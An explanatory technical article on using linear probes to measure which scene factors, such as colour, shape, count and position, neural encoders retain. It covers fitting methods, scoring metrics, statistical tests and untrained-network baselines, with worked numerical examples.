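# Linear probes of known scene factors: finding which attributes a representation retains

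## What a linear probe of scene factors measures

A linear probe is a simple statistical model that researchers fit to a neural network's internal output to measure how well that output predicts a known property of the network's input. The input might be a picture of a red cube beside a blue sphere, and the property might be whether anything in the picture is red. The output is a long list of unlabeled numbers, so nobody can tell by looking at it whether it retains information about this property. If a weighted sum of the numbers predicts whether pictures contain red, including pictures that weren't used to choose the weights, then the numbers are correlated with the presence of red.

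Researchers who generate their own pictures know every colour, shape and position in them. They can fit one probe per property and compare the scores to profile what the network's output retains and loses. The profile is hard to interpret because people have drawn at least four different conclusions from a high score.

### Encoder, representation and probe

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image or a text into a vector, an ordered list of often several hundred numbers. This vector is called the representation of the input. Researchers also probe vectors from a network's intermediate layers, which are called representations too. No single position in the vector has to correspond to anything a person would name.

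A scene factor is a property that the experimenter knows because she set it when generating the scene, such as a colour, a shape or the number of objects. The modality is the form in which the scene reaches the encoder, usually an image or text.

Let h be a representation with d numbers in it, and let z be the factor. The probe computes a prediction

ẑ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

The experimenter encodes thousands of scenes, and a fitting routine finds the weights w and the constant b that make the predictions closest to the factor's known values. She then encodes new scenes and scores the predictions for them. For a yes-or-no factor such as "contains red", the prediction depends on whether the same kind of sum exceeds a threshold.

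The encoder stays frozen while the probe is fitted, which means that its weights do not change. If they could change, fitting the probe would also train the encoder to produce the factor, and the score would no longer describe the original encoder. The essential condition is that fitting the probe does not affect the encoder. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes probes that learn at the same time as the encoder without influencing what it learns.

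### Where the method came from

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave the method its name. It compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once without disturbing it. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier at each layer of an image classifier to predict the image's category. In ResNet-50, a deep network for recognising objects in photographs, the probes' error fell from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.31 at the last layer measured, with almost no increases from one layer to the next. This regularity surprised them because the training objective applies directly only to the final layer.

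The idea is slightly older in research on language. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces it to two 2015 papers by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the same categories that the network had learned to distinguish, but they pointed out that the probes could use any other set of labels. Probes of scene factors use the factors as labels.

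### Why researchers generate the scenes

Photographs are poorly suited to this kind of probing. Someone has to label them, and Belinkov notes that probing studies are therefore limited to the properties that existing datasets annotate. Properties are also correlated in photographs. For example, a picture with a table probably has a chair too.

A program that draws scenes removes the labelling problem because it records each scene's contents before drawing it. CLEVR, the best-known collection of such scenes, has three to ten objects per scene, in three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours. The experimenter can also change one thing and redraw the scene, which gives matched pairs that no collection of photographs offers. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) describes scenes in which the objects swap colours so that every object changes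 colour, while all positions, shapes, sizes and camera movements stay fixed. In a second set, the objects swap positions and keep their colours.

The same written description can also produce a caption, so that an image encoder and a text encoder receive the same scene. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) reports one set of such probes fitted to image representations and another fitted to text representations, both for the same factors.

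An invented example, for illustration only, shows what the experimenter has in hand. Each scene has between one and five objects, with each number equally likely. Each object is red, blue, green or yellow, and is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, and the program chooses colour and shape independently. It draws the objects in a row and writes a caption that lists them from left to right. One such scene has the caption "a red cube, a blue sphere, a red cylinder", and these are some of its factors:

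| Scene factor | Value in this scene |
| --- | --- |
| Number of objects | 3 |
| Contains red / blue / green / yellow | yes / yes / no / no |
| Contains a cube / sphere / cylinder | yes / yes / yes |
| Number of red objects | 2 |
| Pairs with a red object left of a blue one | 1 |
| Contains a red sphere | no |

Unlike the rows above it, the last row depends on binding, which means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which object. The scene contains a red object and a sphere but no red sphere. An encoder that kept only a list of colours and a list of shapes would not retain which colour belongs to which shape.

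### Four claims behind one score

Suppose a probe predicts "contains red" almost perfectly from an encoder's output. People have taken such a result as support for any of these:

1. The representation contains information about the factor.
2. A linear model can extract that information.
3. Training put it there.
4. The model uses it.

Information can certainly be absent. In a black-and-white photograph a red car and a green car may come out the same grey, and then no amount of expertise recovers the colour. Neural encoders rarely lose information so completely, however. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, by which processing an input can never add information about a property of it:

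I(factor; representation) ≤ I(factor; input).

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The two sides are equal if every distinct input gets a distinct vector, which they consider a mild assumption for the language model BERT. The representation then contains exactly as much information about the property as the original sentence, regardless of what the network learned.

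A representation can contain a factor that a linear probe can hardly recover. The invented scenes allow 271,452 different captions (12 kinds of object in rows of one to five). Suppose a text encoder numbered the captions in shuffled order and output only the serial number. That number would contain every factor in the table, since anyone with the numbering could look up the scene, but a linear probe on it would do hardly better than guessing.

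A representation can contain information in a form that a linear model cannot extract. Similarly, a printed telephone directory contains the owner of every listed number, but finding an owner from the number alone would take days because the entries are sorted by name. In Alain and Bengio's example, a hex dump of a lion image file holds at least as much information as the picture on the screen, but only the picture helps a person decide whether to run.

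Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. They fix a family V of allowed predictors and ask how much the best of them gains from the input X when predicting Y:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V is the smallest expected prediction loss (a negative log-likelihood) that any member of V can reach. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian spread, it is R-squared, the usual score for a linear regression, multiplied by the variance of Y. Usable information can grow through computation, as it does when somebody decrypts a message. An encoder can therefore make colour easier to extract than it was from the pixels, even though it adds no information about colour.

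Researchers disagree about which probe to use. Pimentel and colleagues define probing as estimating mutual information, so they recommend the strongest probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate. But by their account, this mutual information is nearly the same for every encoder that gives different inputs different representations, so it is a poor profile of what a particular representation retains. A linear probe measures only how well a factor can be decoded linearly, so a low score does not show that the factor is gone. In the misalignment experiments, nonlinear probes often scored higher than linear ones, including for colour, while linear models did well on horizontal and vertical position in several settings.

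A high probe score does not by itself show that training made a factor recoverable. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of a small, untrained classifier of handwritten digits reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) give a general reason. With enough random features, a linear model can recover almost any factor that varies smoothly with the input, so a high score should be compared with the score from the same network before training.

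A linear probe can show that a representation retains an attribute, but not that the model uses it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed CLEVR scenes to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. They asked only whether one particular object was present. A linear probe on the internal vectors of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, still estimated the number of other objects in the scene with an average error of 0.60, against 2.00 for the baseline, although the correct answer does not depend on that number. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore treat probing as a measure of what is available in a representation, with no implication about causes. Neuroscientists have the same problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite work on human vision in which researchers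 could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

A model may also use an attribute only weakly. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested two vision-language models on 355 pairs of construction scenes, identical except that a worker stood near an excavator in one and far from it in the other. Probes could tell near from far, with AUROC scores of 0.82 and 0.91 (0.5 is guessing), but the models still classified 74% and 100% of the far scenes as hazardous. The worker's position did have some effect, since the models gave the near scene a higher hazard score in 79% and 73% of the pairs. The difference was usually too small to overcome a strong tendency to call any scene with a worker and an excavator hazardous.

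Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) report results in *Decodable but Not Actionable* that bear on all four claims. They wrote out engineering sketches as text, with the type and numeric parameters of each element, and tested eight language models on which of eight relations, such as parallel, tangent or concentric, holds between two elements. Scores are macro-F1, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.125. A linear classifier on the raw geometric parameters scored 0.372 and a nonlinear one about 0.70, so the input already contained the relation, but mostly in a form a linear model could not use. Linear probes on the language models' internal vectors scored 0.678 to 0.720. Pretraining accounted for 0.174 to 0.220 of that, measured against the same networks with random weights. For a property of the whole sketch, whether it has too few constraints, too many or the right number, probe scores were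 just as high, but pretraining accounted for only 0.041 to 0.051 of them.

Liang and colleagues then had the models name the relation themselves. The models scored between 0.028 and 0.344 on pairs where the probes scored 0.683 to 0.725. This gap needs careful interpretation because the probes had learned from labelled examples and the models had not. Light fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs substantially improved the answers of the three models that received it. A model may also do badly because the question's format is unfamiliar. The comparison shows that information the probes could read did not reliably reach the models' answers under those conditions, but not that the models never use it.

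Belinkov criticizes the probing literature for switching between "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them, and for often taking a low score to mean that a property is missing. Defining two terms avoids most of this confusion. A factor is retained if a probe predicts it from the representation better than stated baselines do. A factor is used if altering or removing its encoding changes the model's output. Establishing use requires such an intervention, because a factor can be retained without being used.

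### Two senses of "shortcut"

The word "shortcut" turns up in this field for two unrelated problems, one in the probe and one in the encoder.

A probe can predict a factor through a proxy factor, another factor that correlates with it. In the invented scenes, a single object is red a quarter of the time, while a row of five contains red about 76% of the time. A probe that picked up only the number of objects would therefore predict "contains red" better than guessing.

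After training, an encoder can retain only the factor that was easiest to learn. If colour alone is enough to match every training image to its caption, colour is a training shortcut, and training puts little pressure on the encoder to retain shape as well.

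## From scene description to fitted probe and score

The program that generates a scene records it as a list of objects, but a linear probe can only predict numbers, so the experimenter has to turn each record into numerical targets. She also has to choose a vector from the encoder, a fitting method and a score, and each choice can change which factors the encoder appears to retain.

### Turning a scene into targets

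The simplest target is a presence vector, which has one entry per attribute. An entry is 1 if at least one object has the attribute and 0 if none does. For the invented scene "a red cube, a blue sphere, a red cylinder", the colour vector is (1, 1, 0, 0) in the order red, blue, green, yellow. The shape vector is (1, 1, 1). Several entries can be 1 at once, unlike in ordinary image classification, where each picture is put in exactly one category.

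A count vector gives the number of objects with each attribute, so the colours become (2, 1, 0, 0), and the entries add up to 3, the total number of objects. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) uses this kind of target, the number of times a rectangle or a trapezium appears in a sample. Predicting counts requires more information than predicting presence, since an encoder could retain that the picture contains red without retaining how many objects are red.

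A relation count is the number of ordered pairs of objects that stand in a given relation:

N(A left of B) is the number of pairs (i, j) where object i has attribute A, object j has attribute B, and i is left of j.

In the example, red is left of blue once, blue is left of red once, and red is left of red once. A row of n objects has n(n − 1)/2 left-of pairs, which is 1 for two objects and 10 for five. Relation counts therefore tend to grow with the number of objects, so a probe could partly predict them from that number alone.

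Continuous values such as position can usually serve as targets unchanged if they describe what the program drew. Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of cartoon scenes with four people and two animals. The program stores the direction each person faces as a number between 0 and 1 but draws only four directions, so different stored numbers can produce the same picture. Even a perfect probe could recover only which quarter of the range the number fell in, which limits R-squared to about 0.94. Kutluozen and colleagues excluded twelve other stored numbers, for shirt colours, because they never vary.

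Hue needs more care because it is circular. On a scale from 0 to 1, red is at 0, green at 1/3, blue at 2/3, and red again at 1. Hues of 0.01 and 0.99 look almost the same, so an encoder will probably give them similar vectors, yet a linear probe should output a number near 0 for one and near 1 for the other. If it outputs 0.5 for both, it predicts cyan for a red object. Kutluozen and colleagues saw this failure when they probed drawings of a single face, where the predicted hues deviated from the true ones at both ends of the scale.

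The usual remedy is to replace hue h with two targets,

s = sin(2πh) and c = cos(2πh).

The two reds now have nearly identical targets, (0.06, 1.00) and (−0.06, 1.00). The experimenter fits one linear probe to each coordinate and, to recover a hue, computes the angle of the predicted point (c, s). The same encoding works for rotation if the period is right. A plain square looks the same after a quarter turn, so its period is 90 degrees. A hue that covers only a small part of the circle doesn't need this encoding. Skin hue in SVG-World, for example, runs only from 0.05 to 0.11.

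### Choosing the vector

Most current image encoders are transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and compute a vector for each patch at every layer. Many also have an extra vector, the class token, which is meant to summarise the whole picture. A probe for a whole scene needs a single vector, so the experimenter either uses the class token or averages the patch vectors.

Kutluozen and colleagues predicted the positions of the figures in SVG-World from DINOv3, an image encoder trained without labels, using either the class token or the averaged patches. Switching from the class token to the averaged patches raised R-squared from 0.87 to 0.91 for the small animals but lowered it from 0.89 to 0.77 for the larger people. A profile based on the class token alone would have shown the positions of people and animals as about equally well retained.

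Even the average can be computed in different ways. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) leaves the class token out of the average for some encoders and includes it for others. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, the study with the swapped colours and positions, averages only the patches that a given object covers, weighting each patch by how much of it the object fills. This produces one vector per object, but the experimenter has to supply the object's location. A probe that finds "red" in such a vector therefore benefits from location information that a probe on the whole scene does not get.

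CLIP is a pair of encoders from OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Each encoder ends in a projection head, a layer that maps its output into the space where pictures and captions are compared, so researchers must also choose whether to probe before or after the head. The head is a linear map, so in principle it cannot make a factor easier for a linear probe to recover, though it can remove one. Kutluozen and colleagues probed CLIP before the head in their cartoon scenes. The vector before the head is better for finding out what the image encoder retained, and the vector after it is better for finding out what is available when CLIP matches a picture to a caption.

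Probing intermediate layers gives the experimenter more scores to choose from. Zhou recorded 32 blocks of a vision encoder, the module that connects it to a language model, and 28 language-model layers, 61 places to fit a probe in all. Reporting only the best score exaggerates the result. If 61 useless probes had independent scores with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best would on average score nearly 0.05 above chance. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but the experimenter should still choose the layer using different scenes from those behind the reported score. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* first chose each model's layer by its score on held-out images, then repeated the choice inside a cross-validation and found the same ranking of models.

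A claim that one model retains more than another is incomplete without the probe used, because a more flexible probe can reverse the result. *CoRe* (2026) compares a new image model with a control trained only to match images with captions. The task was to label the regions of photographs, scored from 0 to 100 by the overlap between predicted and true regions. The new model was 5.45 points behind the control with a linear probe and 1.49 points behind with a small nonlinear network. It was 1.18 points ahead with an attentive probe, which learns how to combine vectors from different parts of the image.

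### Fitting the probe

For a count or a continuous value, the standard method is ridge regression. It chooses the weights w and constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (zᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where hᵢ is the representation of scene i, zᵢ is the target, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first term is the prediction error. The second discourages large weights, and the penalty λ sets how strongly. Without it, a probe with 768 weights and only a few hundred training scenes can usually match every training target exactly, including the noise, and then do badly on new scenes.

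For a yes-or-no target, logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability,

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·hᵢ + b))),

and minimises

−Σᵢ aᵢ [zᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖².

If every scene has weight aᵢ = 1, a probe for an attribute that appears in 90% of scenes is biased towards predicting that the attribute is present. Zhou used class-balanced weights, which give scenes from the rarer class a larger aᵢ so that both classes have the same total weight.

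Ridge regression can also predict categories. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) gives each category its own column of zeros and ones, fits all the columns by ridge regression, and predicts the category with the largest output. This is quick and often good enough, but the outputs are not probabilities and can fall below 0 or above 1.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, trained one probe for all the colours. If a scene contains red and blue, its target assigns half the probability to each. The probe then learns to rank the colours within a scene, whereas separate logistic probes each learn whether one particular colour is present.

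Before fitting, the experimenter usually standardises the representation by subtracting each number's mean over the training scenes and dividing by its standard deviation over those scenes, so that the penalty applies equally to all of them. She must use the same means and standard deviations for the test scenes, because computing them from all the scenes would leak information about the test set into the fit. The leak is usually tiny for means but can be larger for steps such as principal component analysis, which replaces the original numbers with a smaller set of combinations chosen for their variance.

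She chooses λ by cross-validation. She divides the training scenes into, say, five parts, fits the probe on four of them with each candidate λ, and measures the error on the fifth. She repeats this until each part has been held out once, then keeps the λ with the lowest average error, refits on all the training scenes, and scores the test scenes once. Nested cross-validation repeats this procedure with different test sets. *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025) used it to predict human ratings of 1,000 everyday objects from the internal vectors of an image generator. Each of the five test sets had 200 objects, and the other 800 were used to choose the penalty and fit the probe.

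The choice of λ can matter a great deal. With a single centred feature, ridge regression shrinks the ordinary least-squares prediction by the factor

Σh² / (Σh² + λ).

If Σh² is 20 and λ is 1, predictions keep 95% of their size. Dividing the feature by √20 leaves its information unchanged but reduces Σh² to 1, so predictions keep only half their size. Kutluozen and colleagues saw this effect in an untrained copy of DINOv3, because the features of their untrained networks had 14 to 29 times less variance than those of the trained ones. With λ fixed at 1, the untrained network reached an R-squared of 0.33 from its class token. Cross-validating λ doubled this to 0.66, but raised the trained network's score only from 0.88 to 0.91.

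Their results also show that the choice of penalty can change which pooling method scores higher. With the fixed penalty, DINOv3's class token scored 0.88 and its averaged patches 0.82. With the cross-validated penalty, the class token scored 0.91 and the patches 0.93. Standardising removes differences in overall scale, but the best λ still depends on the number of scenes, the noise and how strongly the features correlate with one another, so a value that works for one encoder doesn't tell you what will work for another. Braunstein and colleagues, for example, chose a penalty of 150 for the text encoder and searched between 8,000 and 14,000 for the image generator's output, with a different number of components for each.

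### Keeping scenes apart

All versions of a scene must go in the same set when scenes are split into training and test sets. Suppose the program draws each layout in two styles, and a random split puts one drawing in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe can then do well by matching the second drawing to the first, even if it would fail on a new layout. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore split by scene identifier, which keeps both styles of a layout in the same set. Zhou likewise kept the near and far images of each construction scene together. For robot recordings, *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) keeps whole episodes together, since neighbouring video frames are nearly identical.

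A random split causes a subtler problem when there are few possible scenes. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) generates scenes with two objects of different shapes, each in one of eight colours. That allows only 192 combinations, so 5,000 images cover each about 26 times. A random split would put nearly every combination in both the training and test sets, so the test would measure recognition of familiar combinations in new positions. The study instead splits by combination, which tests whether the probe works on combinations absent from its training set. Both tests are legitimate, but their scores cannot be compared.

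### R-squared, and why it can be negative

R-squared compares the probe's squared error with the error of always predicting the mean:

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)².

Suppose five test scenes contain 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 red objects, and the probe predicts 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5. The squared errors sum to 1. Predicting the mean, 2, for every scene would give squared errors that sum to 10, so R² is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

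Suppose a second probe predicts 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Its predictions put the scenes in perfect order and have a correlation of exactly 1 with the true counts, but their squared errors add up to 120, so R² is −11. R² on new data can be negative because, despite its name, it is not the square of anything, and it has no lower limit. A negative value means only that predicting the mean would have given a smaller squared error.

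R-squared can be negative even when a probe's predictions correlate with the true values, and this happens in practice when the test scenes differ from the training scenes. Kutluozen and colleagues fitted position probes on each of SVG-World's two drawing styles and tested them on the other. R-squared fell to −58.8, although the predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.38 in one direction of transfer and 0.53 in the other. The features had different scales in the two styles. After they rescaled the predictions using half of the new style's scenes, R-squared was 0.16 and 0.31.

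Some researchers clip negative scores to zero, so readers cannot distinguish a probe that found nothing from one that found the right direction but the wrong scale. Clipping also inflates averages. If a useless probe scores 0.04, −0.05, 0.03 and −0.06 on four test sets, the true average is −0.01, but the clipped average is about 0.02. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* instead clips scores at −1 and marks the clipped values. This keeps a chart readable and still shows that the probe failed, but does not show how far below −1 the score fell.

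### Scoring presence

Plain accuracy, the share of scenes the probe gets right, is a poor measure for presence because many attributes appear in almost every scene. If a CLEVR-style program draws three to ten objects, with each number equally likely, and makes each object metal or rubber by a coin flip, about 97% of the scenes contain metal. A probe that always predicts metal is then about 97% accurate without using the representation.

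Suppose that 90 of 100 test scenes contain a cube. One probe predicts a cube in every scene. Another correctly classifies 80% of the scenes of each kind, 72 of the 90 with a cube and 8 of the 10 without.

| Score | Always answers yes | Right in 80% of each kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.41 |

Accuracy can rank a probe that ignores its input above one that detects the attribute. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on scenes with the attribute and its accuracy on scenes without it. A probe that ignores its input gets 0.5 on average, however common the attribute is.

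It helps to report a probe's true positive and true negative rates as well as their average, because the average alone can hide a difference between them. *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (2026) does this for probes on vision-language models. For combinations of shape and colour, the probes were fairly good at confirming those that were present and consistently poor at rejecting those that were absent.

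The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the correlation between the yes-or-no predictions and the truth. With TP and TN for correct yes and no answers, and FP and FN for wrong ones,

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The second probe's MCC is (72·8 − 2·18) / √(74·90·10·26), or 0.41. For the first probe the denominator is zero, so the MCC is set to zero by convention. The second probe's MCC is low because only 8 of its 26 "no" answers are right. If half of the scenes contained a cube and the probe were still right on 80% of each kind, its MCC would be 0.60. MCC is therefore lower when a probe's answers about rare cases are unreliable, but equally sensitive probes can get different MCCs for attributes with different frequencies. Balanced accuracy is safer for a profile across attributes.

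Both scores depend on the threshold at which the probe's output counts as a yes, but AUC (called AUROC in Zhou's study) does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen scene with the attribute gets a higher output than a randomly chosen scene without it, with ties counting half. Suppose three scenes with a cube get outputs of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two scenes without one get 0.6 and 0.2. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, balanced accuracy is only 0.58. Such a large gap suggests that the representation separates the scenes reasonably well but the threshold is poorly chosen.

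### Comparing scores of different kinds

A balanced accuracy of 0.75 for "contains red" and an R-squared of 0.50 for horizontal position do not show that the encoder retains colour better than position, because the same information can produce both scores. Suppose an object's horizontal position follows a bell curve, and the representation contains a noisy copy of it from which a probe reaches an R-squared of 0.50. If the experimenter asks only whether the object is in the left or right half, the same noisy copy gives a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.75.

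*Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* reports near-perfect probe accuracy for colour and shape but only partial recovery of 3D position, and concludes that the models represent appearance more strongly than layout. The gap between these scores is weak evidence by itself, because naming one of a few colours is easier than recovering a coordinate to several decimal places. The conclusion may well be right, though, and the study supports it with other evidence, including how much of the variance each factor accounts for.

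Comparing scores can be misleading even when they share a unit. Braunstein and colleagues measured the typical size of their probes' errors on human ratings from 1 to 5, and found lower errors for attributes typical of living things than for the others. Some of that difference could come from lopsided ratings instead of better representation. If 950 of 1,000 objects get a 1 for "does it have feathers?" and the rest get a 5, always predicting the mean gives an error of 0.87. If the ratings for another question are spread evenly across the scale, the same strategy gives 1.41.

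A common scale is the share of the possible improvement over a stated baseline:

improvement = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline).

A rescaled score of zero means no better than the baseline, and one means perfect. A balanced accuracy of 0.80 becomes (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60, and an AUC of 0.83 becomes 0.67. R-squared already has this form, with the mean as its baseline. The baseline can also be another encoder, such as the untrained network, against which DINOv3's R-squared of 0.91 becomes (0.91 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66) = 0.74. With the fixed penalty, the same calculation gives 0.82, so a poorly tuned baseline makes training look more valuable than it is.

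The common scale matches scores for different kinds of target only at its two ends. In the left-or-right example, an R-squared of 0.81 corresponds to a rescaled balanced accuracy of 0.71, and an R-squared of 0.25 to one of 0.33. Large differences between rescaled scores are still informative, but a gap as small as 0.71 versus 0.66 is not enough to rank different kinds of target.

### One attribute at a time, or the whole scene

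The scores so far judge each attribute separately. Uselis and colleagues use a stricter criterion. Their probe gives every colour a number, and a scene counts as correct for colour only if every colour that is present gets a higher number than every colour that is absent:

lowest output among present colours > highest output among absent colours.

Suppose a scene contains red and blue, and the probe outputs 2.1 for red, 0.8 for blue, 0.9 for green and −1.0 for yellow. The present colour scores higher than the absent one in three of the four possible pairs, but green scores higher than blue, so the whole scene counts as wrong.

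Scores under such a rule fall quickly as the number of attributes grows. If a probe gets each of the four colours and three shapes right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all seven right in 70% of scenes. Chance accuracy also differs between attributes. A random ranking puts the right two colours on top in one scene out of 28 when two of eight possible colours are present, and the right two shapes on top in one scene out of three when two of three possible shapes are present. A colour score of 0.50 is therefore much further above chance than a shape score of 0.50. The rule also doesn't work if a scene contains every possible value, because there are no absent values to compare with the present ones.

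Per-attribute scores are better for a profile, since they show which attributes the encoder lost. The all-or-nothing score is more useful when a later step needs the complete description of a scene, because a single wrong colour would spoil the result.

### Could the score be luck?

A permutation test asks how often a score this good would arise if the representation had nothing to do with the factor. The experimenter shuffles the true values among the test scenes, scores the same predictions against them, and repeats this many times. Braunstein and colleagues, who used 2,500 shuffles, computed

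p = (number of shuffles with a lower error than the real data + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1).

The smallest possible p-value is 1/2,501, or 0.0004. On the image generator's final output, 99.74% of the probes had a p-value below 0.05. On the text encoder's output, four attributes failed in at least one test set. For three of them, including "is it a person?" and "does it have feathers?", nearly all the objects had the same rating, so the probe had few examples of any other rating. Failures on these three attributes are therefore weak evidence that the encoder doesn't retain them.

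With 229 attributes and a threshold of 0.05, about 11 would pass by chance even if the representation contained no information about any of them. A small p-value also does not imply a large effect. With 10,000 scenes, a correlation of 0.03 gives a p-value well below 0.05 but an R-squared of about 0.001. If several images show the same scene, the shuffle should move them as a block, or the test will treat them as independent evidence.

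A confidence interval shows how large the effect might be. In the bootstrap, the experimenter draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with repeats allowed, recomputes the score, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. She should draw whole scenes, for the same reason she splits by scene. Fedzechkina and colleagues report 95% intervals separately for each attribute in their CLEVR scenes, which helps because rare attributes have wider intervals. The second cube probe's balanced accuracy of 0.80 came from 100 scenes, but only ten had no cube, and its interval runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.93.

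To compare two encoders, a researcher should score both on the same resampled scenes each time and record the difference. Hard scenes then lower both scores, so their effect on the difference largely cancels out. *CoRe* uses paired intervals of this kind, and its lead of 1.18 points with the attentive probe has an interval from 0.53 to 1.89.

An interval computed over test scenes reflects only the variation due to the choice of test scenes. It leaves out variation due to the choice of training scenes, which is why Kutluozen and colleagues repeated their analysis with five different splits. It also leaves out variation from training the encoder, since the initial weights and the order of examples are random and two runs with different seeds produce different encoders. Refitting the probe with a new seed does not capture this variation. If the probe is a ridge regression, the seed has no effect,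 because ridge regression has a single best solution for given data.

Kutluozen and colleagues used five random initialisations for the untrained version of DINOv3 but only one trained copy of each encoder. Almost everyone uses a single trained copy of large public models, because retraining them is expensive. One copy is enough for a claim about that published copy, but a claim about a training method needs several runs. Suppose three encoders trained with method A reach R-squared values of 0.61, 0.70 and 0.76, and three trained with method B reach 0.66, 0.72 and 0.79, each with an interval of ±0.01 over scenes. B is slightly better on average, but a researcher who had trained one encoder with each method could have found A ahead by 0.10, with the intervals far apart.

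## Baselines for a high score, and what a low score leaves open

A linear probe can score well even on an untrained encoder, because the encoder still turns each picture into hundreds of numbers that depend on its content, and the probe can often combine those numbers into a good prediction. A researcher therefore needs to know how the same probe scores on an untrained network and on the raw picture or caption before crediting a high score to training. A low score is also ambiguous, because the encoder's output vector may contain the factor in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

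### Why random features can be enough

Suppose someone applies a thousand formulas to a picture, each combining the pixels in a different random way. Most of the results change when a figure in the picture moves, each in its own way, even though no formula was designed to measure the figure's position. Plotted against how far right the figure stands, each result traces a curve. A suitable weighted sum of a thousand different curves can approximate almost any smooth curve, including one that rises steadily as the figure moves right.

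Kutluozen and colleagues state this as a proposition, which follows from older work on random features. Let ψ_ω(x) be one random feature of a picture x, where ω stands for its randomly drawn settings, and suppose its size never exceeds K. The encoder outputs d such features, drawn independently:

f(x) = (ψ_ω₁(x), …, ψ_ω_d(x)) / √d.

Let z(x) be the list of k factors. Each factor has a complexity of at most R, a number that is small if the factor varies gently with the picture and large if it varies abruptly. Choose any error ε and any failure probability δ. If

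d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a matrix W of probe weights for which

E‖W f(x) − z(x)‖² ≤ ε.

Every factor in the permitted family equals a weighted average over all possible random features, z_j(x) = E_ω[β_j(ω) ψ_ω(x)]. The encoder supplies a random sample of d features, and the probe applies the weights β_j to that sample. The expected squared error of the sample average is at most K²R²/d, which shrinks as d grows. Summing over the factors bounds the expected total by kK²R²/d, and Markov's inequality then bounds the probability of a large error.

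The proof doesn't depend on training, but the proposition doesn't establish what happens at the widths people use. With K = 1 and R = 3 (values chosen only for illustration), guaranteeing an average R-squared of 0.88 for twelve positions with a failure probability of 0.05 would take 18,000 features, while DINOv3's class token has 768. The guarantee is probably very loose, though. In a simulation with two factors, Kutluozen and colleagues recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. The proposition also guarantees only that good weights exist, and the experimenter still has to find them from a limited number of scenes.

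### Trained and untrained encoders on the same scenes

The practical test is to fit the same probes to a random-initialised encoder, which has the same architecture but untrained weights. Kutluozen and colleagues did this for the positions of the people and animals in SVG-World. With the penalty fixed at 1, they got these R-squared values from DINOv3:

| Objects | Class token, trained | Class token, untrained | Averaged patches, trained | Averaged patches, untrained |
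| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Animals | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

Probes on the trained class token score nearly the same for people and animals, but training raised the score much more for the animals, which are smaller than the people. The increase is largest for a turtle's horizontal position, which scores 0.76 with the trained encoder and 0.03 with the untrained one.

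These figures overstate the benefit of training because the fixed penalty lowered the untrained encoder's scores. With the cross-validated penalty from the previous section, the average gap between the trained and untrained class tokens shrinks from 0.55 to 0.25. Kutluozen and colleagues report that a gap remains on the animals.

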